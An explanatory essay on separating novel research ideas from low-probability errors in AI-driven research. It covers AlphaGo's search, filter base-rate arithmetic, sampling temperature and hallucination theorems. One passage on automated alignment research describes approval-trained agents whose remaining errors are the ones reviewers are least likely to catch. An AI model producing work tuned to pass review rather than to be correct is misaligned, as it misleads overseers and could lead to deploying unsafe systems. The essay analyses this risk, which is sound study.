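# Telling genuinely novel ideas apart from low-probability errors in automated research

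## Why a rare good idea and a rare mistake look the same to a language model

Automated research is the use of AI systems to propose ideas, test them and write up the results, with people doing less of each step. Most such systems are built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text which words are likely to come next. A research idea that nobody has had before is unlikely under such a model, more or less by definition, and so are most mistakes. Separating the two therefore requires something besides the model's own probabilities. This problem is older than language models, and a board game match in 2016 illustrates it.

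### Two moves at 1 in 10,000

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. In the second game, its move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a placement that professionals had learned to avoid. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that the commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. In the fourth game, Lee's unexpected move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board, led AlphaGo to make a series of bad replies, and Lee won.

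Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a player making each move at 1 in 10,000. The figure for move 37 is better sourced. In the documentary about the match, which Coconote has transcribed, a team member describes looking inside the program and finding 1 in 10,000 as the probability that a human would choose the move. For move 78, a poster in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* remembered Hassabis saying "less than 1 in 10,000" in an interview, and could only guess which part of the program the number came from. Both are round numbers from the company that made AlphaGo, and they are probably accurate to an order of magnitude, which is enough for the comparison.

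The meaning of such a number depends on how the program works. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a version from a few months before the match. One neural network, the policy network, takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it each time to make the move the human had played more probable. After training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A probability of 1 in 10,000 from this network means that strong human players would hardly ever play there. It doesn't measure whether the move wins or loses, which the program estimates separately with a value network that takes a position and predicts the winner.

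A search procedure ties the two networks together. It runs through many imagined continuations of the game, and at each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through a move, P is the policy network's probability for that move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q so far, but one has P = 0.3 and the other has P = 0.0001. The search tries the unlikely move only after it has tried the likely one about 3,000 times, when the likely move's bonus u has shrunk to the size of the unlikely move's. If the positions that follow the unlikely move turn out well, Q comes to matter more than P, the search visits the move more often, and AlphaGo plays it, because AlphaGo always plays the move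 with the most visits. Move 37 was presumably chosen this way.

The same formula worked against AlphaGo at move 78. One forum poster reasoned that the program must have searched the wedge very little before Lee played it. AlphaGo then took about its usual minute and answered at K10. In a tweet quoted in the thread, Hassabis said that this reply, move 79, was the mistake, and that the program's evaluation did not reflect it until around move 87.

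Move 78 was less clearly a good move. A post in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move"* (2018) reports the view of Kim Myungwan, a professional of the highest rank, that the wedge fails if Black answers at L10. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the later Go program KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after it. Lee was behind, though, and the move may still have been his best chance. So the usual story, in which AlphaGo recognised one brilliant move and overlooked another, is slightly too simple. AlphaGo's search recognised the value of move 37, which experts had taken for a blunder, but missed the answer to move 78, which experts called divine and later analysis seems to refute. The policy network gave both moves the same probability, which did not help in judging either.

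### What the probability of a text measures

A language model is in effect a policy network for text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The software generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. This is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens.

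Every long text is extremely improbable on this measure. If each of the 200 tokens in an abstract has a probability of one half, the whole abstract has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even if its content is routine. Researchers therefore usually adjust for length and report perplexity, p(x₁, …, xₙ) raised to the power −1/n, which for this abstract is 2. A higher perplexity means a more surprising text. But perplexity measures the wording of an idea, and the probability of the idea itself is the sum over its many possible wordings, which nobody can compute directly. Perplexity can therefore be high for an old idea in odd phrasing or low for a new idea in stock phrases.

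The deeper problem is that the main phase of training does not directly reward truth. Developers adjust a language model to make the text in its training data more probable, the same objective that Silver and his team used on human Go moves. A model that met this objective perfectly would reproduce the frequencies with which people write one thing after another. It would therefore give a widely repeated false belief a higher probability than a true statement that nobody has yet made.

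Suppose a model is halfway through a proof, at a point where the next symbol is nearly always "≤", but once in 10,000 draws it produces "≥". Usually this is a slip, and everything after it is worthless. Occasionally the inequality does run the other way, and the symbol begins an argument that nobody has written down. The slip is a low-probability error, meaning a wrong output to which the model gave a small chance. The correct "≥" may be the start of a novel idea, meaning one that is absent from prior work and holds up. When the model draws the symbol, its probability is the same in both cases.

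Good ideas are rarer than mistakes because there are far more ways to go wrong than to go right. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and strong players are right to ignore most of the moves they never consider. A language model's low-probability outputs are presumably similar, with a few good ideas among many bad ones.

On familiar questions, a low probability is still some evidence of error, because people write down true things more often than any particular falsehood. Further training on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers also shifts probability towards outputs that people approved or that passed a test. The model's probabilities may therefore help indicate whether an answer is correct when a question resembles those problems. They are least informative about ideas unlike anything in the training data or the tests, which are the ideas researchers most need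 to judge.

Some evidence from creative writing suggests that unusualness is a weak guide to quality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages of fiction, some by human authors and some by language models, and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both alone and in context. The team measured how unusual each expression was by computing its perplexity from counts of word sequences in the models' training text, which is a very direct measure of how much an expression differs from the training data.

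The writers were more likely to judge unusual expressions creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of (log) perplexity. Yet they judged only about 9% of the expressions in the most unusual quarter creative. They called an expression original in about 7% of all judgements in the study, so selecting by unusualness alone helped very little. It also missed good material, since about a quarter of the creative expressions were less surprising than average. The difference between human and model writing is more worrying for automated research. In the human passages, more unusual expressions fitted their context as well as ordinary ones did, but in passages by the two openly documented models in the main study, the fit got worse as the expressions got more unusual. The percentages reflect writers' taste in short-story phrases and will not carry over to research ideas,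 though the direction of the effect seems likely to.

### Generators, filters and four outcomes

AlphaGo handled its improbable moves by splitting the work between a generator, which proposed candidates, and a filter, which accepted or rejected them. The policy network was the generator, and the value network and the search acted as the filter. Nearly every system for automated research makes the same split.

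It matters whether a filter is a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a mechanical check, such as a unit test, a benchmark score, or a formal proof checker. A judge is a person or a model that rates the candidate by opinion. AlphaGo combined elements of both. Its value network was a judge, since it only estimated who would win. Its search also used rollouts, in which a fast, weak policy played the game to its end and the rules of Go determined the result exactly, though for a badly played game. When Silver and colleagues compared versions of the program, the one that averaged the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. They attributed this to the two evaluations being complementary.

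A judge that learns from examples can fail in the same way as a generator. When the team first trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, and its squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million new positions, each from a different game the program played against itself, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234 respectively. Such games are easy to generate and the rules always determine a winner, but few research fields can produce new, correctly labelled cases this way.

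A filter also changes what the generator needs to do. If the filter is good, the generator can often be wrong, as long as it proposes a wide range of promising candidates. In AlphaGo, further training on wins produced a policy network that beat the original in more than 80% of their games, yet the original, which was trained to predict human moves, worked better inside the search. The paper suggests this may be because humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates on the single best one.

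In research the filter's task is also harder than deciding whether a candidate wins. Take a generator that someone has asked to prove an open conjecture. Its output can be

- new and right: a valid proof that nobody had found;
- new and wrong: an argument that no one has made before, with a hole in it;
- right but already known: a valid proof that has been in a journal for decades, perhaps in another field's vocabulary;
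- right but beside the question: a valid proof of something weaker, or of a reading of the conjecture that its author never intended.

A person who asks a system for a new proof wants one that is also correct and answers their question. A proof checker rejects new but incorrect proofs almost perfectly, but it accepts rediscoveries and proofs of the wrong statement. Catching a rediscovery requires a literature search, which can miss earlier work. Catching a proof that doesn't address the question requires someone who understands why the question was worth asking. A system with an excellent verifier can therefore still produce mostly disappointing results. Knowing that every proof passed the checker doesn't establish how many were novel and how many were only unfamiliar to the people who read them.

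### The arithmetic of filtering

How much a filter helps depends on three quantities. The base rate *b* is the share of good candidates before any filtering. The sensitivity *s* is the share of good candidates that the filter accepts, and the false positive rate *f* is the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Among everything the filter accepts, the share that is good is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

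Suppose a generator produces 10,000 research ideas, of which 1% are good, and a filter accepts 80 of the 100 good ones. If the filter also accepts 10% of the 9,900 bad ideas, it accepts 990 of them, and only about 7% of the accepted ideas are good. With a false positive rate of 1%, it accepts 99 bad ideas, and about 45% of the accepted ideas are good. At 0.1%, it accepts about 10 bad ideas, and the share of good ones is 89%. The generator and the filter's ability to recognise a good idea are the same in all three cases.

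Other base rates, with sensitivity still at 80%, give these shares of good ideas among those accepted:

| Base rate | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |

Each time good ideas become ten times rarer, the filter's false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same share of good ideas among the candidates it accepts. The ratio of good to bad among accepted candidates is b/(1 − b) multiplied by s/f, where *b* is the share of all candidates that are good, *s* is the filter's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a filter that already catches 80% of the good ideas can improve this ratio by a factor of 1.25 at most. With *b* at 1% and *f* at 10%, perfect sensitivity would raise the good share of accepted candidates from 7% to only 9%. Cutting the false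 positive rate tenfold improves the ratio tenfold, and there is no similar limit on further improvement. When good ideas are rare, *f* has to be smaller than roughly *b* times *s*, or more than half of what the filter accepts will be bad.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to determine. To measure *f*, someone must already know which candidates are bad, which requires either a better filter than the one under test or waiting to see which candidates fail. The value of *f* also depends on which bad candidates arrive, and a generator that learns from the filter's verdicts will produce more of the bad candidates that pass. Combining filters helps less when they make the same errors. Two filters that each pass 10% of bad candidates would together pass 1% if their errors were independent, but close to 10% if their errors were mostly the same.

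Using AI systems to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would not by itself raise the share of accepted results that are good. A system that proposes a hundred times as many ideas, with the same *b*, *s* and *f*, delivers a hundred times as many good results and a hundred times as many accepted mistakes. There are also reasons to expect a high *f* in alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of the work has no clear criteria of success, so it depends on judges where other fields can use a verifier. They add that training agents to win human approval makes the errors that remain mostly ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers miss. AlphaGo's own evaluation revealed its bad reply to move 78 within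 about eight moves, and the mistake lost it only one game. In alignment research, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

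## Raising the sampling temperature

A filter can only accept ideas that a model proposes, so a model that keeps proposing familiar ideas is of little use to research, even with a perfect filter. The easiest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. These include good unusual tokens but also low-probability errors, which accumulate over a long text.

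### How temperature changes the odds

At each step a language model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a probability pᵢ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 does not change the token probabilities. Below 1, the most likely tokens become even more likely, and close to 0 the software picks the most likely token every time. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together, and at very high temperatures every token is about equally likely.

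Suppose that at a decisive point in a research proposal the model gives 0.90 to the usual token, 0.02 to an unusual token that would begin a good idea, and 0.01 to each of eight tokens that would begin a mistake. The formula then gives:

| Temperature | Usual token | Good unusual token | Eight bad tokens together | Bad draws per good draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.85% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
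| 1 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 77% | 4.1% | 19% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5% | 42% | 5.7 |
| Extremely high | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8.0 |

Going from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the good token nearly four times as likely, from one in 50 draws to about one in 13. The bad tokens' probabilities grow by a larger factor, because raising the temperature helps a token more the less likely it was. A laboratory with a fast and reliable verifier might accept this trade, since it gets the good token sooner and can throw the rest away. The extra bad candidates matter more when the judge is unreliable.

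The last column equals 8 × (0.01/0.02)^(1/T), which approaches 8 as T grows. If the good token had started at 0.005, below each of the bad ones, heating to T = 2 would have lowered the ratio from 16 to about 11, but no amount of heating could have brought it below 8. At high temperatures the ratio depends almost entirely on how many good and bad tokens there are, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all would be bad at any given point.

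Temperature also leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaMuse*, a paper on designing algorithms with language models. Two tokens that are equally likely at T = 1 stay equally likely at every other temperature. So if a good next token and a mistaken one each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1, changing the temperature cannot make the good one more likely than the mistaken one.

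This needs a qualification for whole texts, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each step. Consider two continuations of two tokens, each with a probability of 1%. The first starts with a 1% token where the model gave another token 99%, and its second token has a probability of 100%. The second continuation chooses twice among ten equally likely tokens. At T = 2 the first continuation rises to about 9%, while the second stays at 1%. Raising the temperature can therefore separate two equally likely texts, but it favours the one with a single unlikely token where another was almost certain. That unlikely token could be a reversed inequality that opens a new proof or a typing error.

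### How errors compound

An unusual idea may need only one or two improbable tokens, after which the model has to work it out carefully. Temperature applies to every token, including the hundreds that should be routine. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, about 61% of 500-token texts (0.999⁵⁰⁰) will be free of fatal mistakes. At 0.5% per token, only 8% will be. At 5,000 tokens, the length of a short paper, even the 0.1% rate leaves fewer than one text in a hundred without a fatal mistake.

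If a routine step offers one sound token at probability 0.999 and one fatal token at 0.001, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases the error rate per step from 0.1% to about 0.5%. Combining this with the table gives a rough yield. At T = 1, the chance that a text contains the good unusual token and then no fatal token in 500 routine steps is 0.02 × 0.61, or about 1.2%. At T = 1.3, it is 0.041 × 0.08, or about 0.3%. The higher temperature about doubles the chance of getting the good unusual token but cuts the chance of a good finished text to about a quarter.

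This calculation is crude because it assumes that mistakes are permanent and independent of each other. Recent reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can go back and correct a mistake. But a model continues from the text it has already produced, so one uncorrected mistake tends to lead to others.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine older models 100 multiple-choice exam questions, with ten attempts at each, and had them reason step by step. No model's accuracy changed significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1.0. They also tested one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at higher temperatures. Its accuracy fell quickly above 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text had become incoherent. This is roughly the pattern that compounding errors would produce, since a tiny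 error rate per token does little harm until it amounts to about one error per text.

### What tail-cutting methods discard

Developers limit this damage by removing the least likely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to a chosen value *p*. In an example from Google Cloud, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. Min-p sampling ties the cutoff to the model's confidence by removing every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.90, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.10.

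All of these methods limit how errors compound. At a routine step, most of the fatal tokens have tiny probabilities, and a cutoff sets those to zero. A user can then raise the temperature with much less harm to the text.

At the decisive step, the results depend on luck. In the example above, a top-p of 0.92 keeps the usual token and the good one and removes all eight bad ones. If the software then raises the temperature to T = 2, it draws the good token 13% of the time and never draws a bad one. This works only because the example gave the good token twice the probability of each bad one. If the good token had started at a probability of 0.005, any probability cutoff low enough to keep it would also have kept the eight bad tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes the good token in either case.

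A tail-cutting method filters outputs only by the model's own probability, so it rejects the most unusual ideas along with the worst mistakes. It would have removed Move 37, which AlphaGo's policy network gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With about 250 legal moves in a position, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 1 in 250, so even a min-p fraction of 0.05 puts the cutoff at 1 in 5,000 or higher. AlphaGo's search could still return to Move 37 because it only postponed unlikely moves.

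### Experiments with stories, poems and household problems

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested whether temperature controls how creative a model's output is. They gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2.0. Thirty-six people each rated five of the 31 resulting stories on five-point scales for novelty, typicality, cohesion (whether the sentences and events connect) and coherence (whether the story is easy to follow). To judge novelty and typicality, they compared each story with the one the model writes when it always takes the most likely token.

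Each extra unit of temperature added 0.31 points to novelty and 0.24 points to incoherence (how hard the story was to follow). Over the whole range, both ratings moved by roughly half a point. Typicality and cohesion did not change significantly. The paper calls the link with novelty weak and the link with incoherence moderate, but those labels reflect how much of the variation in ratings the full statistical model explained, including differences between participants. Although the slope was slightly steeper for novelty, both effects were only about twice their standard errors and the raters did not agree very well about which stories were novel, so this is weak evidence that temperature affects novelty more than incoherence.

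The team also used a top-k of 50, which limits sampling to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, because text quality deteriorates quickly without a limit. This excluded very unlikely tokens, which probably explains why people could still follow stories written at a temperature of 2.0 when GPT-3.5 had produced gibberish at 1.6. In a separate analysis of 100 stories per temperature, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that the stories written at high temperatures overlapped heavily in content with those written at lower ones. Raising the temperature mostly made the model produce the less common stories in fewer samples.

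A later paper, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), measured the gain in originality and the loss in quality on the same outputs. The team used OLMo-7B, a small open model, because its training text is public and they could check what it had copied. They tested the base version, which had learned only to predict text, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a household problem with an odd collection of objects. Originality *o* was the share of short word sequences in an output that did not occur in the training text. Quality *q* was a score that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned using a five-point checklist. The team combined the two using the harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q), which is high only if both are high. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18.

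These are the average quality and combined scores, with originality measured on five-word sequences:

| Temperature | Stories: quality | Stories: combined | Poetry: quality | Poetry: combined | Problems: quality | Problems: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
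| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

As the temperature increased, the combined score for stories and household problems rose and then fell, while the score for poetry rose and levelled off. In the stories, the share of unseen sequences climbed from 30% at the lowest temperature to 55% at the highest, but quality dropped by nearly two thirds between 1.0 and 2.0. The best temperature was different for each task, so a user can't look it up in advance. The lowest temperature did not give the best quality on any task, so it isn't a safe choice either. A version of the same model with further training to follow instructions beat the best of these combined scores on every task without raising the temperature.

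The scoring counts a close paraphrase of a training sentence as original, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately with human annotators' ratings (0.53 to 0.62). The bigger limitation for automated research is that the table gives averages. A system with a good filter discards most candidates and depends on the best few, so a temperature that lowers average quality could still produce more excellent outputs per thousand.

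### Perplexity as a measure of unusualness

Perplexity may not reliably identify promising ideas in high-temperature output, because raising the temperature tends to raise perplexity by making the model sample less probable tokens. In the stories studied by Peeperkorn and colleagues, higher perplexity was associated with higher novelty ratings but had no significant association with coherence.

Perplexity is poor at telling a good surprise from a bad one, however. Suppose a 20-token phrase has 19 routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, and ends with one of the tokens from the earlier example. Its perplexity is 1.11 with the usual token, 1.34 with the good unusual token, and 1.39 with a bad one. Perplexity rises with either unusual token, but the difference between the good phrase and the bad one is tiny and comes entirely from the probabilities assumed in the example.

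In their study of creative writing, Saakyan and colleagues calculated perplexity without relying on a model. For each word, they found the longest run of words leading up to it that also occurs in the training text, and counted how often that run continues with the same word. In the most unusual quarter, only about 9% of judgements were "creative". This wasn't just because some raters were strict, since 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter were not rated creative by any writer who read them.

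Perplexity can mislead in both directions. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" uses common word sequences, yet a writer praised it for its foreshadowing. GPT-5's phrase about morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" has much higher perplexity, but it didn't fit its passage. Newer models were not clearly better at making surprising expressions fit. For each standard deviation of extra perplexity, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 16% in text from OLMo-7B and by about 38% in text from the newer and larger OLMo-2. The trend was in the same direction for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but it was not significant with five passages from each model.

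### Temperature in research and in current models

Another problem is that a higher temperature may change the wording of a research idea without changing the idea itself. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 for new cache-replacement algorithms, which decide what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full. They ran 1,200 proposals, sampled at a temperature of 1, in a simulator with 30 workloads, and compared how often each one had the requested item in the cache. Most behaved much like textbook rules, such as removing the item that has gone unused for longest. Showing the models their own earlier proposals did not help, and the paper describes the benefit of higher temperatures as marginal.

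GPT-4o once proposed removing the least frequently used item from a cache, and another time proposed giving each item a priority that rises with every use and removing the item with the lowest priority. These are the same algorithm and give identical results in the simulator, but a measure based on word sequences would count them as two ideas. Ma and colleagues prefer to insert randomly chosen dictionary words before the model forms an idea, which adds randomness at the start of a proposal without disturbing every later token. This method produced up to 1.78 times as many distinct cache algorithms as the other model-based methods they tried.

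Makers of many newer commercial models no longer let users change the temperature. Google Cloud at first advised users of Gemini 3 to leave it at 1.0, and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. That contradicts Renze and Guven's older advice to use 0 for problem solving, though Google Cloud's recommendation comes without published test results. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's software ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and Google plans to return an error in future generations. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, that model ignores them as well. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that changes one of the three from its default.

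OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities from their API calls unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so outside researchers can't raise either model's sampling temperature or compute perplexity from its token probabilities. They can still do both with open-weight models, which they run on their own machines.

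With a closed model, the simplest alternative to raising the temperature is to draw more samples. A good token with a 2% chance at the default temperature has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, and the error rate within each text doesn't change. But the filter then has to find the two or so proposals that contain the good token among a hundred, most of them familiar and some of them wrong.

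## Proofs that avoiding errors costs a model breadth

Drawing more samples helps only if the model can produce the good idea at all, and training a model to avoid mistakes may also remove unusual good ideas. Computer scientists study this as a trade-off between validity (producing only correct outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of correct outputs). *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a program that repeats its training examples is valid and a program that can print any string has breadth, so either is easy to achieve alone. Since 2023, several theorems have shown that no program can have both under certain assumptions. How much this matters for research depends on those assumptions.

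### What the training objective rewards

In the main phase of training, the developer's software scores a model *q* on each training text *x* by the loss −log q(x). The loss is zero if the model gave the text a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the texts come from a source with frequencies p(x), the average loss is

L(q) = Σₓ p(x) · (−log q(x)).

The average loss is lowest when q(x) equals p(x) for every text. Suppose 90% of texts on some question give answer A and 10% give answer B. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A more confident model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher average loss, 0.47, even if A is true and B is a common mistake.

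A statement that makes up one text in a million should therefore get a probability of one in a million, whether or not it is true. A good predictor also has to reserve some probability for statements it never saw in training. Giving them none would minimize the loss on the training texts, but developers want a low loss on new text from the same source, where a single statement with probability zero makes the loss infinite. How much probability to reserve depends on how often new statements appear, and the loss does not distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

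A model whose probabilities match real frequencies in this way is calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training tends to produce calibration. Suppose all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up a larger share of real text than of the model's own output. Raising their probabilities slightly would then lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no such gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

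### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that in a simplified setting, a calibrated model must sometimes generate false statements. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assumed that each training document is true and states at most one such fact, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. They also assumed that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another.

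The proof starts by estimating how much of the source's future text will state facts absent from the training data. The Good–Turing method estimates this as the share of training items that appear exactly once, because an item removed at random from the training data is new relative to the rest exactly when it appeared only once.

If half of new text states unseen facts, a model that gives unseen statements no probability is badly calibrated. A calibrated model must give them about half of its probability. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods. Plausible falsehoods of this kind are known as hallucinations. For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

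hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·(facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where M is the Good–Turing estimate and n is the number of training documents. Suppose a million posts each state one fact, half of the posts state a fact found in no other post, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. Each of these falsehoods is a low-probability error, with an average chance of at most about one in a trillion, yet together they make up nearly half of the output. A model that only repeats its training posts avoids them all, but has a miscalibration of 0.5.

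The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120,523, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong. In principle, this excludes much of mathematics. Experimental results are partly arbitrary and partly predictable, so the theorem's bound applies to them only loosely.

The 2025 paper links hallucination to filtering. Kalai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as a filter, which accepts a statement if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They test this filter on an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. If the model is calibrated and possible errors vastly outnumber true statements, the model must generate errors at least about twice as often as the filter misclassifies statements. In that case, a model whose filter misclassifies 10% of the mixture will generate errors at least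 about 20% of the time.

A model can escape these bounds by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed database, but then it proposes nothing new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, if at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true, then on average at least 99.9% of what any model generates beyond its training data is false, whether or not it is calibrated. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrates it on one, which it has no basis for choosing.

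This result is less damaging to automated research than it sounds, because the conclusion nearly follows from the assumption alone. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model can't produce good candidates at a higher rate than random guessing would. A model that has learned some physics or mathematics can do better, because its subject has regularities. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

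### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model that is 30% sure of its answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way.

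They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This rule would suit a system whose answers go straight to a reader, but it would be a bad rule for a generator with a good filter, which can be wrong often because the filter catches most of its errors.

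### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, removed probabilities from the problem. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The candidate languages form a countable collection, meaning that they can be arranged in a list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is in K. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are in K.

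Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied a harder game in which the player must name K, and showed that naming K is impossible for most interesting collections. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later proved that generating from K is possible for every countable collection.

Their method favours smaller languages because no string from K can ever contradict a candidate that contains all of K and more. If the method simply used the first candidate on the list that fits the strings so far, it would never reach K when such a candidate came earlier. Instead, at step *t* it takes the first *t* candidates and discards those that don't fit. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every fitting candidate before it on the list contains it, and it generates from the critical candidate furthest down the list.

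This works because only finitely many candidates come before K in the list. Each one that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string of K, and the adversary eventually shows that string, which rules the candidate out. Once all of these are ruled out, every remaining earlier candidate contains K, so K is critical. Any critical candidate later in the list must be a subset of K, so generating from it is safe.

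But the generator never learns that it has reached this point, so it keeps moving to smaller sets. Suppose K is the set of all positive whole numbers, and every other candidate is a finite set of numbers plus all the multiples of some power of two. After the adversary has shown 1 to 100, the candidate made up of those numbers and the multiples of 1,024 still fits, as does the one with the multiples of 1,048,576. The generator can continue this way forever, producing outputs that are all correct but increasingly sparse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of the good outputs.

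### Validity and breadth together

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that the narrowing extends beyond one method. They proved that, for any collection in which Gold and Angluin's player cannot identify K, no generator in a broad class can eventually produce every unseen string of K and nothing else. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, and later work extended the result to other generators.

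The whole-number example shows why. The adversary starts by listing 1, 2, 3 and so on. To achieve breadth, the generator must at some point be able to produce all the remaining numbers. The adversary then switches to listing only multiples of 1,024. The list is then consistent with K being the narrow language, so to be valid the generator must eventually stop producing the other numbers. Once it does, the adversary goes back to the numbers it skipped, and later switches to multiples of a higher power of two. By repeating this forever, the adversary lists every whole number, and the generator loses its breadth infinitely many times.

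The impossibility remains even when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues found that the chance of failure can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows for generation without breadth, but need not approach zero for generation with breadth from these collections.

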